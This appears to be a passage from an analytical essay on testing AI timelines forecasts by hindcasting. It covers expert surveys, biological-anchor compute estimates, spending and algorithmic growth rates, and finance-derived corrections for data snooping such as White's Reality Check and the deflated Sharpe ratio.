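The experts had some idea of which fields would move first. When Levermore shuffled their dates between milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, though he did this only once. His judgements were also partly subjective, and his 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. Someone grading the same list in late 2026 would mark many more as met, including some of the mathematics milestones, which the experts had placed decades away, so which fields appear slow depends on when the list is graded.

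### Language models surprised people

Forecasts of test scores show the surprise most clearly. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes a mid-2021 contest in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, forecast the best language model scores on two difficult tests as of June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the best model got 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

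Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. His forecasts were much more accurate the following year, when the results for both tests fell near the middle of his predicted ranges.

Surveys were slower to catch up. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a summer 2022 repeat of the 2016 survey. By the time he graded it, nine milestones had happened earlier than the experts' median forecasts and none had happened later. Some of the nine were old achievements that the experts seem not to have known about. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five new ones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. The order in which the experts expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

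This surprise is easy to forget. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the writer Gwern recalls that many people dismissed GPT-3 as disappointing when its paper appeared in May 2020. Half a year later, researchers were saying that they had predicted it all along and that it was "a very obvious result" of extrapolating. Gwern is relying on memory and had argued early for making models larger, so this isn't neutral evidence. But the account fits the forecasts, and experiments on hindsight lead us to expect this kind of mistake.

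### The case for choosing language anyway

Some people did put language at the centre early. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, is closer to modern language modelling. It pays people to compress a sample of Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing text well requires predicting it well, which takes intelligence.

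Turing's test is a precedent for treating conversation as a good sign that AI has arrived, but not for treating text prediction as a good way to get there. The Hutter Prize is a precedent for text prediction, though the idea doesn't seem to have been popular. None of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey was about text prediction as such, and in 2022 Gwern still described scaling up models as a minority approach.

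People write about almost everything they do, so a program that predicts text well has to learn something about most subjects, whereas a chess program learns only chess. Someone could have made this argument in 2016, and I suspect it deserved some weight.

It did not deserve all of it, because people could have made similar arguments for other fields. For example, a roboticist could have said that intelligence develops through acting in the physical world.

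The fair weight for language was above zero and well below 100%, but its size depends on how broadly one defines language. Eight of the 32 milestones involve translating, writing or answering questions, which would justify a weight of about a quarter. Counting only text prediction as language would give it no weight.

### Running every candidate

The remedy is to list the candidate measures of progress from sources of the period, weight them by a rule chosen beforehand, run the model on all of them and report the spread. Grace's 2013 survey similarly recommends favouring contests over retrospective studies, and problems that people singled out early over ones they picked after seeing progress. In contests for programs that solve logic problems, performance rose by 5–15% a year, while studies that used problems chosen afterwards showed significantly faster progress.

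The weighting rule should use only facts that were public on the vantage date. Elton and colleagues similarly argue that restricting a study to funds that held over $15 million at the start doesn't bias it, because the researcher knows a fund's size before seeing its performance. For AI, the rule could weight fields equally, by their share of papers at a major conference, or by their share of the milestones in an expert survey.

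Suppose a hindcast starts in July 2017, shortly after the survey results came out, and weights each of five proxies by its number of milestones. The dates below are invented.

| Proxy | Milestones | Weight | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written language | 8 | 33.3% | 2030 |
| Image recognition | 3 | 12.5% | 2035 |
| Games | 7 | 29.2% | 2040 |
| Speech | 3 | 12.5% | 2045 |
| Robotics | 3 | 12.5% | 2070 |

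The weighted average is about 2040, ten years later than the date from language alone. Those ten years correspond to the 0.9 points that Elton and colleagues found in mutual funds. If the target capability arrived in 2032, the language-only hindcast would miss by two years and the weighted one by eight. The eight-year miss is the better guide to how the method would have performed in 2017.

Equal weights would give 2044, and dropping language, on the grounds that no milestone concerned text prediction, would give about 2046. The person choosing the rule knows which field won, so showing a few reasonable rules is better than relying on one. The report should also include the full range, from 2030 to 2070. Each proxy also has uncertainty that the table leaves out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 26 researchers in the 2016 survey estimated when human-level translation would have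 even odds, and the middle half of their answers ran from 5 to 12 years.

Averaging the dates isn't always right. The comparison with mutual funds is imperfect because someone who holds five funds earns their average return, but AI might need only one successful approach. If the five fields are alternative routes to the target, the earliest date matters most. Five independent routes that each had a 20% chance of succeeding by 2030 would give a 67% chance that at least one did. Real routes share hardware and ideas, so the figure would be lower. If the target requires AI to do everything, including physical work, the slowest field matters most and the date is closer to 2070. The forecaster should therefore define the target and choose how to combine the proxies before running anything.

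### Choosing an outcome to score against

A hindcast also needs an outcome, and general AI is a poor one because people don't agree on what would count. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The questions are logically similar, but Alexander gives the median answers as 2061 and 2138. The forecasting site Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI, and only the harder one requires, for example, a machine that can assemble a Lego set.

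While the arrival date is unknown, agreement with current forecasters does not show that a hindcast is correct. Many of them also extrapolate from language models, so a language-only hindcast would tend to agree with them even if they were all wrong. Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's forecast partly by comparing it with current views, saying that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible when current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This may well be right, since today's forecasters know more than she did in 2020.

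Expert opinion also drifts. Alexander found that between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone forecast moved three years later, even though AI was advancing quickly. He suspects people partly answer with whatever number of years away sounds reasonable. A hindcast could therefore match the consensus in one year and miss it a few years later, even if nothing about AI had changed.

It is better to score something observable, such as the compute used in the largest training run of a given year, which a forecaster in 2016 could have predicted for 2020. If training compute grew 2.8-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the largest run in 2020 would use about 61 times as much compute as the largest in 2016. At fourfold growth it would use 256 times as much, and at elevenfold growth more than 14,000 times. These predictions are far enough apart that even rough data would be enough to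 tell which was closest.

Progress can also be measured by the cost of the largest training run. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, while Planned Obsolescence forecast that one would pass $1 billion by 2025. Companies often keep these costs secret, so the forecaster should name the source that will be used to determine them.

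Test scores work too, if the test existed on the vantage date. MMLU came out in September 2020, so we can use it to score a hindcast from 2021 but not one from 2016. Someone who picks a test afterwards may pick one on which AI happened to do well, which reintroduces survivorship bias through the choice of outcome. Milestones like those in the 2016 survey avoid this problem, but they need a judge and a grading date. For example, Levermore marked the high-school essay as unmet in February 2023, while Alexander counted it as met that year.

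These outcomes test only parts of a timelines model. Comparing forecasts of training compute with actual training compute can show whether the model's growth rate was right, but a model with the right growth rate could still be badly wrong about how much compute transformative AI requires.

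## Setting the compute requirement and the spending path

A timelines model also needs an estimate of how much computation the target requires and a forecast of when someone will be able to afford it. Both depend on several smaller choices, most of which careful people could have made very differently in 2010 or 2016. Anyone making these choices today has a good idea which values produce a forecast of 2030 rather than 2050.

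### From a brain to a training run

People have been estimating the brain's computation for decades without narrowing it down much. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the retina, whose workings scientists understood best, to estimate 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil gave 2 × 10¹⁶. Both figures appear in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a sceptical essay by the founder of MIRI. A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 could therefore have defended any value between them, a range that spans a factor of 2,000. A 2020 review by Joe Carlsmith, which Astral Codex Ten summarises, still gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

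An error in the estimate of the brain's speed is roughly squared in the training requirement, because a larger network also needs more training. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy suggests that a model ten times bigger might need a hundred times as much training computation. A 2,000-fold range in estimates of the brain's speed then becomes a four-million-fold range in training computation, which takes about 12 years to cross if that computation grows 3.6x a year. No later measurement favours either end of the range, but someone who now expects AI soon has a reason to prefer Moravec's figure.

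Unlike Cotra, Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain and left out the compute needed to train it. By late 2005, the supercomputer BlueGene/L was already 28 times faster than Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. A forecaster following his method in 2010 would have had to conclude that the hardware was already good enough. If speeds doubled every year, supercomputers would have reached Kurzweil's figure in about 2012.

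The idea that training a model might take billions of times more computation than running it became normal only with deep learning, so earlier forecasters did not overlook something obvious. As Yudkowsky points out, people in 1988 wrote a chess program and then ran it, and they could train neural networks only a few layers deep. Even in 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a famous machine learning contest, averaged 107 separate models, because researchers had no standard way to turn much more computation into much better results.

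Some people had thought about how much computation it would take to create intelligence, as opposed to running it. Yudkowsky recalls that in about 2006 somebody online added up the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history and got around 10⁴³ operations. So in 2010, estimates of training compute ranged from zero to far more than any computer people could build would provide.

By 2016 large training runs were common enough that a forecaster could have used training as the anchor. The low end might have been a human childhood, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds comes to 10²⁴ operations. The high end would still have been evolution. Today we know that the plain childhood figure is too low, since Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and did not transform the world. A hindcast from 2016 still has to include the childhood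 figure in its range, and it can't use the well-known scaling laws for language models, which date from 2020.

A hindcast set in 2010 that starts from training computation has thus already corrected the biggest mistake in the forecasts of the time. It may be a reasonable test of today's method, but it provides very little evidence of what people would have predicted then.

Cotra's method also depends on task length, the time a system must work before it gets useful feedback. She considered three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. Epoch AI gives the typical training requirements for these ranges as 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP, and reports that Cotra considered task length the largest source of uncertainty. If compute grows 3.6x a year, it takes nine years to increase by the five orders of magnitude between the requirements for the shortest and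 longest ranges.

Reinforcement learning researchers already worried about delayed rewards, but nobody in 2010 or 2016 seems to have used the idea to forecast AI. The only defensible range of delays for a hindcast from either year is therefore the full one, from seconds to years.

Hindsight seems to favour the middle range. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems now complete tasks that take people hours, which rules out "seconds", and that most human projects don't take years. The first argument doesn't quite follow, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's parameter concerns how much work the system does in training before it gets feedback. Language models spend most of their initial training predicting the next word, where feedback is almost immediate, and some can now do hours of work, which could even favour the shortest range.

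### Prices and budgets

Forecasters in 2010 would probably have been too optimistic about the price of computation. Kurzweil expected the power of a $1,000 computer to grow ten-billion-fold in 26 years, or to double about every nine months. Some versions of Moore's law had prices halving every 18 months. Cotra observed in 2020 that prices had recently been halving more like every three or four years, though she assumed 2.5. A fair range of halving times for 2016 is probably 18 months to four years. In Epoch's later figures, computation per dollar improves by 35–60% a year, so the price halves every 1.5 to 2.3 years. Using these figures in a hindcast from 2010 would make the forecast slower, but it would still be look-ahead bias.

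Spending was much harder to predict. When Cotra wrote, the most expensive training run had cost a little over $1 million. She extended the recent trend to $1 billion in 2025, then assumed spending would double every two years until it reached a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. There was some precedent for spending on this scale, since the Manhattan Project had used about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.

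Many people found this path too steep. The reviewer in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* thought Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was too high. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the superforecasters' median was $35 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2024, with spending then doubling every 8.4 years. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, which is 40% of Cotra's figure and about 11 times the superforecasters' median.

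If skilled forecasters could be this wrong about an event two years away, a spending forecast made in 2016 should have a very wide range. At the low end, spending on the largest run might have grown with the economy, at 3% a year. The high end can be based on OpenAI, which started in late 2015 with $1 billion. If the largest run in 2016 cost $1 million, and a forecaster thought a single run might use the whole billion by 2025, spending would grow about 2.2x a year. Epoch estimates that it actually grew around 2.5x a year, slightly above even this range. Forecasters in 2010 had less reason to expect any rise, because researchers didn't yet know how to spend the money usefully.

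### Assumed growth and actual growth

Epoch's estimates also let us check Cotra's and Davidson's growth assumptions one at a time. Davidson's column uses the settings that John Crox reported when he reran the model in 2025.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson, initial settings | Epoch's later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.5–2.6x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | Slow at first | 1.35–1.6x |
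| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3–1.4x | 1.2–1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.4–2.6x | About 2.5x | 10.7–12x |

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the assumed growth rate at 3.6x and the actual rate at 10.7x. Crox gives about 2.5x and 12x. The two disagree mostly about what the old models assumed, probably because neither model has a single growth rate.

In Cotra's projection, spending grows about fourfold a year until 2025, so effective compute grows nearly sevenfold a year. Growth then slows to the rates in the table. In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, effective compute grows about fivefold a year once investors notice AI's potential, then 2.5-fold a year once a single training run can't take a much larger share of the world's chips. Any single growth rate averages over fast and slow years, so it depends on which years are included.

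The gap between 10.7x and 12x is less important. Alexander multiplies 3.6x for physical computation by 3x for algorithms, while Crox starts from Epoch's headline estimate that physical computation grows 4–5x a year. Crox noticed that the separate estimates for spending and price multiply to only about 3.5x at the lower hardware rate. Alexander's 3.6x therefore probably comes from combining those estimates.

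How much of the error is attributed to each parameter depends on which summary is used. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices but "got killed on algorithmic progress". By his numbers, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude per year. By Crox's numbers, they account for only slightly more than half, and physical computation accounts for the rest.

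Most measurements Davidson knew of had algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in choosing a slower doubling time of 2.5 years, which he called conservative. He warned that a more aggressive assumption would put AGI two to five years earlier.

### The rerun that reaches 2030

Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's growth figures alone, but Crox made two changes. The growth figures moved the date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034.

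Crox also changed the compute requirement. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, getting from that level to 100% takes a set increase in effective compute, so Crox could work forwards from the estimated size of existing systems. This cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude. This change alone moved the model's date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

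The 2030 figure is the mean of three scenarios that Crox then built in a spreadsheet, outside the simulation. In two of them, growth slows as training runs become too expensive. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 in the conservative one.

Faster growth explains about five of the roughly eleven years between 2040 and late 2028 if it is applied before the lower compute requirement, and about three if it is applied after. The lower requirement explains the rest. At least for Davidson's model, Alexander is too generous in concluding that correcting the growth rates would have made the old forecast look prescient.

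Like the new growth rates, the new compute requirement makes this a refit, because it depends on what AI could do in late 2024. Adding the new growth rate to the model also involved some reverse engineering. Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research effort, so Crox raised the growth of research effort to 2.4x a year to produce the 3x algorithmic progress that Epoch had measured.

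The refit is still useful because it shows that Davidson's equations can produce a date near 2030 without any change to their structure, and that the growth assumptions were much too slow. It can't show that the requirement is now right, because nobody has built the system in question and the 2.5% is a guess (Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible). It also can't show how the model would have performed in 2020 with the inputs people had then.

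### Different inputs, same date

Crox's two changes both made the date earlier, but changes can also cancel each other out. The model has one equation and several adjustable inputs, so many combinations give the same answer. The growth term in the arrival-year formula splits into three parts:

log(yearly growth factor) = log(spending growth) + log(growth in computation per dollar) + log(algorithmic growth)

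Suppose a hindcast from 2016 assumes that computation per dollar grows 1.32x a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.3x. If the target needs seven orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run of 2016, someone who wants the answer to be 2030 needs spending to grow 1.84x a year for 14 years. If the target needs nine, spending has to grow 2.56x a year. They can hide each extra order of magnitude in the requirement by raising the annual growth factor for spending by 18%.

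The two pairs can be told apart by their spending but not by their arrival date. If the largest run cost $1 million in 2016, the largest run in 2025 would cost about $250 million under the first pair and about $4.7 billion under the second. This difference is a good reason to publish and score the whole spending path, even when the final date looks right.

Offsets like this can arise unintentionally. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 online discussion, includes a comment quoting Cotra's assumptions for each anchor. The compute requirement halves every 3.5 years for the childhood anchor, falling by at most two orders of magnitude, and every two years for the evolution anchor, falling by at most five. A decent argument for this difference is that a more wasteful method leaves more room for improvement. But the difference also pulls the dates together, and Astral Codex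 Ten expressed nervousness that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050.

Alexander had the same problem in 2022 when he tested how sensitive Cotra's model was. He made algorithms improve faster, with a halving time of 1.5 years, but he also made prices fall more slowly, lowered economic growth and the share of GDP that anyone would spend, and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of the changes partly offset each other, so changing one input at a time would have given him a better chance of noticing how much algorithmic progress mattered.

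### Can a biological comparison give any date?

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast AI from the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful, and he expects the same to be true of computation. Timing AI would require knowing how fast knowledge of AI grows and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, and neither can be read off a graph. The model is left with "tunable underdetermined parameters", which forecasters can adjust to produce whatever date already sounded reasonable.

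Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could use such a model on the past without cheating. In his essay, a fictional dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy says the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky answers that with hindsight one can look over a thousand trends and find some that continued, but that he doesn't remember people picking out those trends in advance. In the 2025 discussion, one commenter asked why forecasters who can get either 2030 or 2050 from biological anchors don't just admit that their intuition comes first.

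In reply to the 20-watt argument, Karnofsky says in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that AI systems have improved as they used more computation, and began to succeed at tasks like vision as they approached the relevant biological scale. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if power had a similar track record. This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison with the brain is uninformative, but much of the track record is recent, and a forecaster in 2010 had far less of it.

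Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result, and that growth matters much more. The table below tests both positions. It starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, uses the typical requirement for each anchor, and leaves out spending limits.

| Anchor | FLOP required | 2.5x a year | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
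|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Yudkowsky is right that the anchors allow a lot of freedom. With growth of 3.6x a year, the choice of anchor can put the date anywhere from 2029 to 2052, which covers most of the dates people argue about.

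Alexander is right about the average. Weighting the exponents as Cotra weighted her anchors gives about 10³⁴·⁶, almost exactly the requirement for medium tasks, and weighting all six equally gives 10³⁴·³. Dropping the evolution anchor lowers Cotra's average by less than one order of magnitude, or about a year and a half of growth at 3.6x a year. By contrast, raising growth from 3.6x to 10.7x a year brings the date for medium tasks forward by ten years.

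But the cancellation depends on fixing the weights beforehand. Cotra chose hers in 2020 without knowing the outcome, whereas someone running a hindcast chooses them now and could move all the weight from long tasks to short ones. At a growth rate of 3.6x a year, that would bring the date forward by nine years, nearly as much as tripling the growth rate would. Alexander isn't sure whether the cancellation shows that the method works or was just luck.

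A model can also set its compute requirement without biological anchors. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes an Epoch model that is similar to Cotra's but takes the requirement from scaling laws. Its default inputs give a median of 2036. The model also uses more recent data for growth, so its earlier date doesn't show that the biological anchors made Cotra's forecast later.

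Yudkowsky's other test is harder to answer. He says that if algorithms merely halve the computation needed every two or three years, people should be able to match GPT-2 using only pre-2017 methods and about twice the computation. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap between the LSTM and the Transformer that was much larger than twofold.

The evidence from chess is more mixed. Paul Christiano, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, found that modern software would have let the 1995 computer chess champion win with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. But old software can't reach modern performance no matter how much hardware it gets. The 50-fold gain, like the one Hernandez and Brown measured, is therefore a gain in reaching an old level of performance, while a timelines model needs the rate of progress towards new levels.

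### Ranges, a spending distribution and a marked table

Researchers can limit these problems in a hindcast by taking a range for each input from sources of the period and recording the ranges before calculating any dates. They should use a fixed rule to calculate each midpoint from its range. If the period has no source for an input, they should say so and use the full range of plausible values.

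Spending in particular needs a distribution rather than a single value. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as the halving time of compute prices. In the 2016 example, there are nine orders of magnitude to go. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that spending grows 1.03x a year, 50% that it grows 1.5x and 25% that it grows 2.2x. The corresponding arrival dates are 2052, 2038 and 2032. Entering the actual rate of 2.5x as a single value gives 2030 and leaves out this uncertainty.

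The results should include a sensitivity table that changes one input at a time and marks each value that nobody could have had at the forecast date. The table below does this for the same example. With every input at the middle of its range, the forecast reaches the target in 2038.

| Input | Range for 2016 | Arrival | Value known only later | Arrival with that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's operations per second | 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2030–2046 | None settled | n/a |
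| Task length in training | No source, so three orders of magnitude either way | 2031–2045 | None settled | n/a |
| Total compute requirement | Combines the two rows above | n/a | Crox's cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude | 2029 |
| Price of computation | Halves every 1.5 to 4 years | 2034–2041 | Improves 1.35–1.6x a year | 2034–2037 |
| Spending | Grows 1.03–2.2x a year | 2032–2052 | 2.5x a year | 2030 |
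| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows 1.2–1.4x a year | 2036–2040 | 3x a year | 2028 |

The first two rows also contain some hindsight that the columns don't show, because the idea of using training computation and task length came later.

Varying spending across the estimates available in 2016 produces the widest range of forecast dates, so what people then believed about spending deserves the most careful research. Varying algorithmic efficiency produces the narrowest range, but using its later value moves the date the most, because that value is far outside what sources from the period suggested. A forecaster in 2016 who ran a sensitivity analysis on published estimates would have concluded that algorithms hardly mattered.

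Using the later value for any one of the requirement, spending or algorithms is enough to bring the date to between 2028 and 2030. A person who knows the answer therefore needs to use only one later value, and can truthfully say that every other number in the hindcast comes from 2016.

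## Counting the versions that were tried and dropped

A modeller who uses no later values can still reach the right date by data snooping. The more variants the modeller runs, the closer the best one will come to that date by luck, even if every variant is defensible.

### The best of twenty guesses

Suppose AI has already reached some milestone, and a modeller runs 20 variants of a hindcast to see whether they would have predicted the year. The variants get the general period right but have no other skill. Their predicted dates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the true date, with a standard deviation of 12 years, so a variant misses by 9.6 years on average.

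The chance that one variant lands within two years of the truth is

p = 2Φ(2/12) − 1 ≈ 2 × 0.566 − 1 ≈ 0.13

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A single run would therefore look impressive about 13% of the time. The chance that all 20 variants miss by more than two years is (1 − 0.132)²⁰, or about 6%, so there is a 94% chance that at least one lands within two years.

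Near the true date, the bell curve is nearly flat, with a height of 0.399/12, so the chance of missing by less than t years in either direction is about 0.0665t for small t. This is the same chance as if the misses were spread evenly between zero and 15 years. If N numbers are drawn at random from that range, the smallest is on average 1/(N + 1) of the way along it. The best of 20 variants therefore misses by an average of about 15/21, or 0.7 years.

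| Variants tried | Chance that at least one lands within two years | Average miss of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 9.6 years |
| 5 | 51% | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 76% | 1.4 years |
| 20 | 94% | 0.7 years |

Picking the best variant can also hide a systematic error. If the dates scatter around a year ten years too late, a single run has a 9% chance of landing within two years of the truth, but 20 runs have an 86% chance of producing at least one that does. Publishing only that run would make a method that is usually a decade late look accurate.

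Twenty variants isn't many, either. A modeller who tries three values for each of three inputs has already run 27.

### What snooping did to studies of the stock market

Finance researchers have studied this problem for decades because many of them test their ideas on the same share prices. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) retell the story of a fund manager who searched a United Nations data disc for the best predictor of the American stock market and found that it was butter production in Bangladesh.

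Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, calculated how large the effect can be. Suppose an analyst has 25 shares and 50 facts about each company, all unrelated to how the shares performed. By chance, a fact picked at random will explain about 4% of the differences in performance, while the best of the 50 will explain about 25%.

Most of Lo and MacKinlay's paper deals with a milder practice. Researchers who test theories of share prices often sort the shares into portfolios by company size because earlier studies of the same prices found that size mattered. In one example from the paper, the theory is true and the sorting characteristic explains only 1% of the variation in the measurement errors. With 50 portfolios of 50 shares each, a test that should wrongly reject the theory 5% of the time rejects it 67% of the time. This happens because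 averaging the shares in each portfolio removes most of the random noise but keeps the small accidental pattern that made the characteristic look interesting.

Researchers can engage in data snooping without being dishonest, just by reading each other's papers. AI forecasters have also all seen the same few graphs. Lo and MacKinlay's remedy was to choose a characteristic, collect ten years of new data and test it on them.

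McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, checked whether 97 characteristics that 80 studies had found to predict stock returns still did so in new data. For each characteristic, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that should do best and selling the fifth that should do worst. This earned an average of 0.58% a month in the periods the original studies covered. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

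McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as an upper limit on the effect of snooping and other statistical biases, because some investors may have learned of the findings before publication and traded on them. They attribute the further fall after publication to investors trading on the published research. Publishing a forecast of AI progress presumably doesn't slow that progress, so the 26% figure is more relevant to a hindcast.

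Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) snooped on purpose in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They searched 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those whose link with returns passed a common test of statistical significance, whether or not they made economic sense. After the original sample periods, these ratios kept 51% of their returns, while predictors from peer-reviewed research kept 53%. Predictors that the original papers had explained as a reward for risk did no better than the mined ones.

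A snooped result can still contain something real, and a plausible rationale for a variant is weak evidence that it will hold up. But McLean and Pontiff's predictors had an average of 323 months of data, which limits how much of their performance could be luck. A hindcast of AI progress has much less data. In finance, *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that signals that take more operations to calculate tend to lose more of their performance. The same may apply to timelines models, which tend to have many components.

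### Three corrections for the search

Statisticians have ways to allow for the number of things a researcher tried. Sullivan and colleagues applied one of them, White's Reality Check, to a well-known study of 26 trading rules, such as buying when the price rises above its average over the previous 50 days. The study had tested the rules on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986, and all 26 beat staying out of the market. Sullivan and colleagues pointed out that traders had been trying rules for a century and forgetting the ones that failed, much as failed mutual funds drop out of databases. They therefore compiled 7,846 rules that traders might have tried, and tested the best one against the whole set.

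The check works as follows:

1. Calculate each rule's average daily advantage over the benchmark, and note the highest.
2. Build an artificial history of the same length by drawing short runs of days at random from the real one, using the same days for every rule.
3. Calculate each rule's average advantage in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any real skill, so whatever is left is luck. Note the highest result.
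4. Repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the highest result beats the one from step 1.

Every rule is scored on the same days, so similar rules do well or badly together, and a hundred near-copies count for little more than one. The simplest alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the best rule's p-value by the number of rules. It ignores these similarities, and Sullivan and colleagues found that it gave meaningless results with about 8,000 rules.

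The best rule for 1897 to 1986 was to follow the average price over the previous five days. It earned 18.7% a year, and its p-value was below 0.002 even after the correction. Over the next ten years the same rule earned 2.8% a year, which could easily have been luck. Sullivan and colleagues think markets may have become more efficient, so a pattern can be real and still stop working. In a separate test on S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, the best rule earned 9.4% a year, with a p-value of 0.04 before the correction and 0.91 after it.

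A second method corrects the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the best strategy with the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce. LuxAlgo's *Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, a guide for traders, gives this hurdle as

SR\* = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

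N is the number of independent strategies tried, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For 20 strategies the part in square brackets comes to 1.9, so the luckiest of 20 useless strategies should look about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR\*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

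where SR is the best strategy's Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns, and g₃ and g₄ measure how lopsided the returns are and how often they take extreme values.

Suppose someone tests 20 strategies on 60 months of returns that follow a bell curve, and the best has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30. With no hurdle, the formula gives 99% confidence that the strategy has some skill. But luck alone would give the 20 ratios a standard deviation of about 0.13, which raises the hurdle to 0.245 and lowers the confidence to 66%.

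The third method estimates how often the search picks a bad strategy. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines this as the chance that the strategy with the best results on the data used to choose it ranks below the median on other data. The documentation for fynance's *pbo* software describes how to estimate it. The program divides the record into 16 blocks of time and tries all 12,870 ways of using half of them to choose a strategy and the other half to test it. The estimate is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the test data. If the winner is only lucky, that will happen about half the time.

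### Why the corrections fit AI history badly

All three methods need a long record. Sullivan and colleagues had 27,069 days of prices, but a hindcast that predicts only when transformative AI will arrive has a single outcome, so T is 1. The term √(T − 1) is then zero, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 50% however well the model did. Scoring the largest training run in each year from 2016 to 2025 would give ten observations, but they would not be independent, because a model whose forecast is too low for 2020 will probably be too low for 2021. Bailey and colleagues cite a recommendation against holding out test data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations.

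The third method also breaks the dating rule, because many of its splits use later years to choose a variant and earlier years to test it. That may be acceptable for share returns, which have little trend, but for AI progress it would mean using data from 2020 to 2025 to choose the model that predicts 2010 to 2015.

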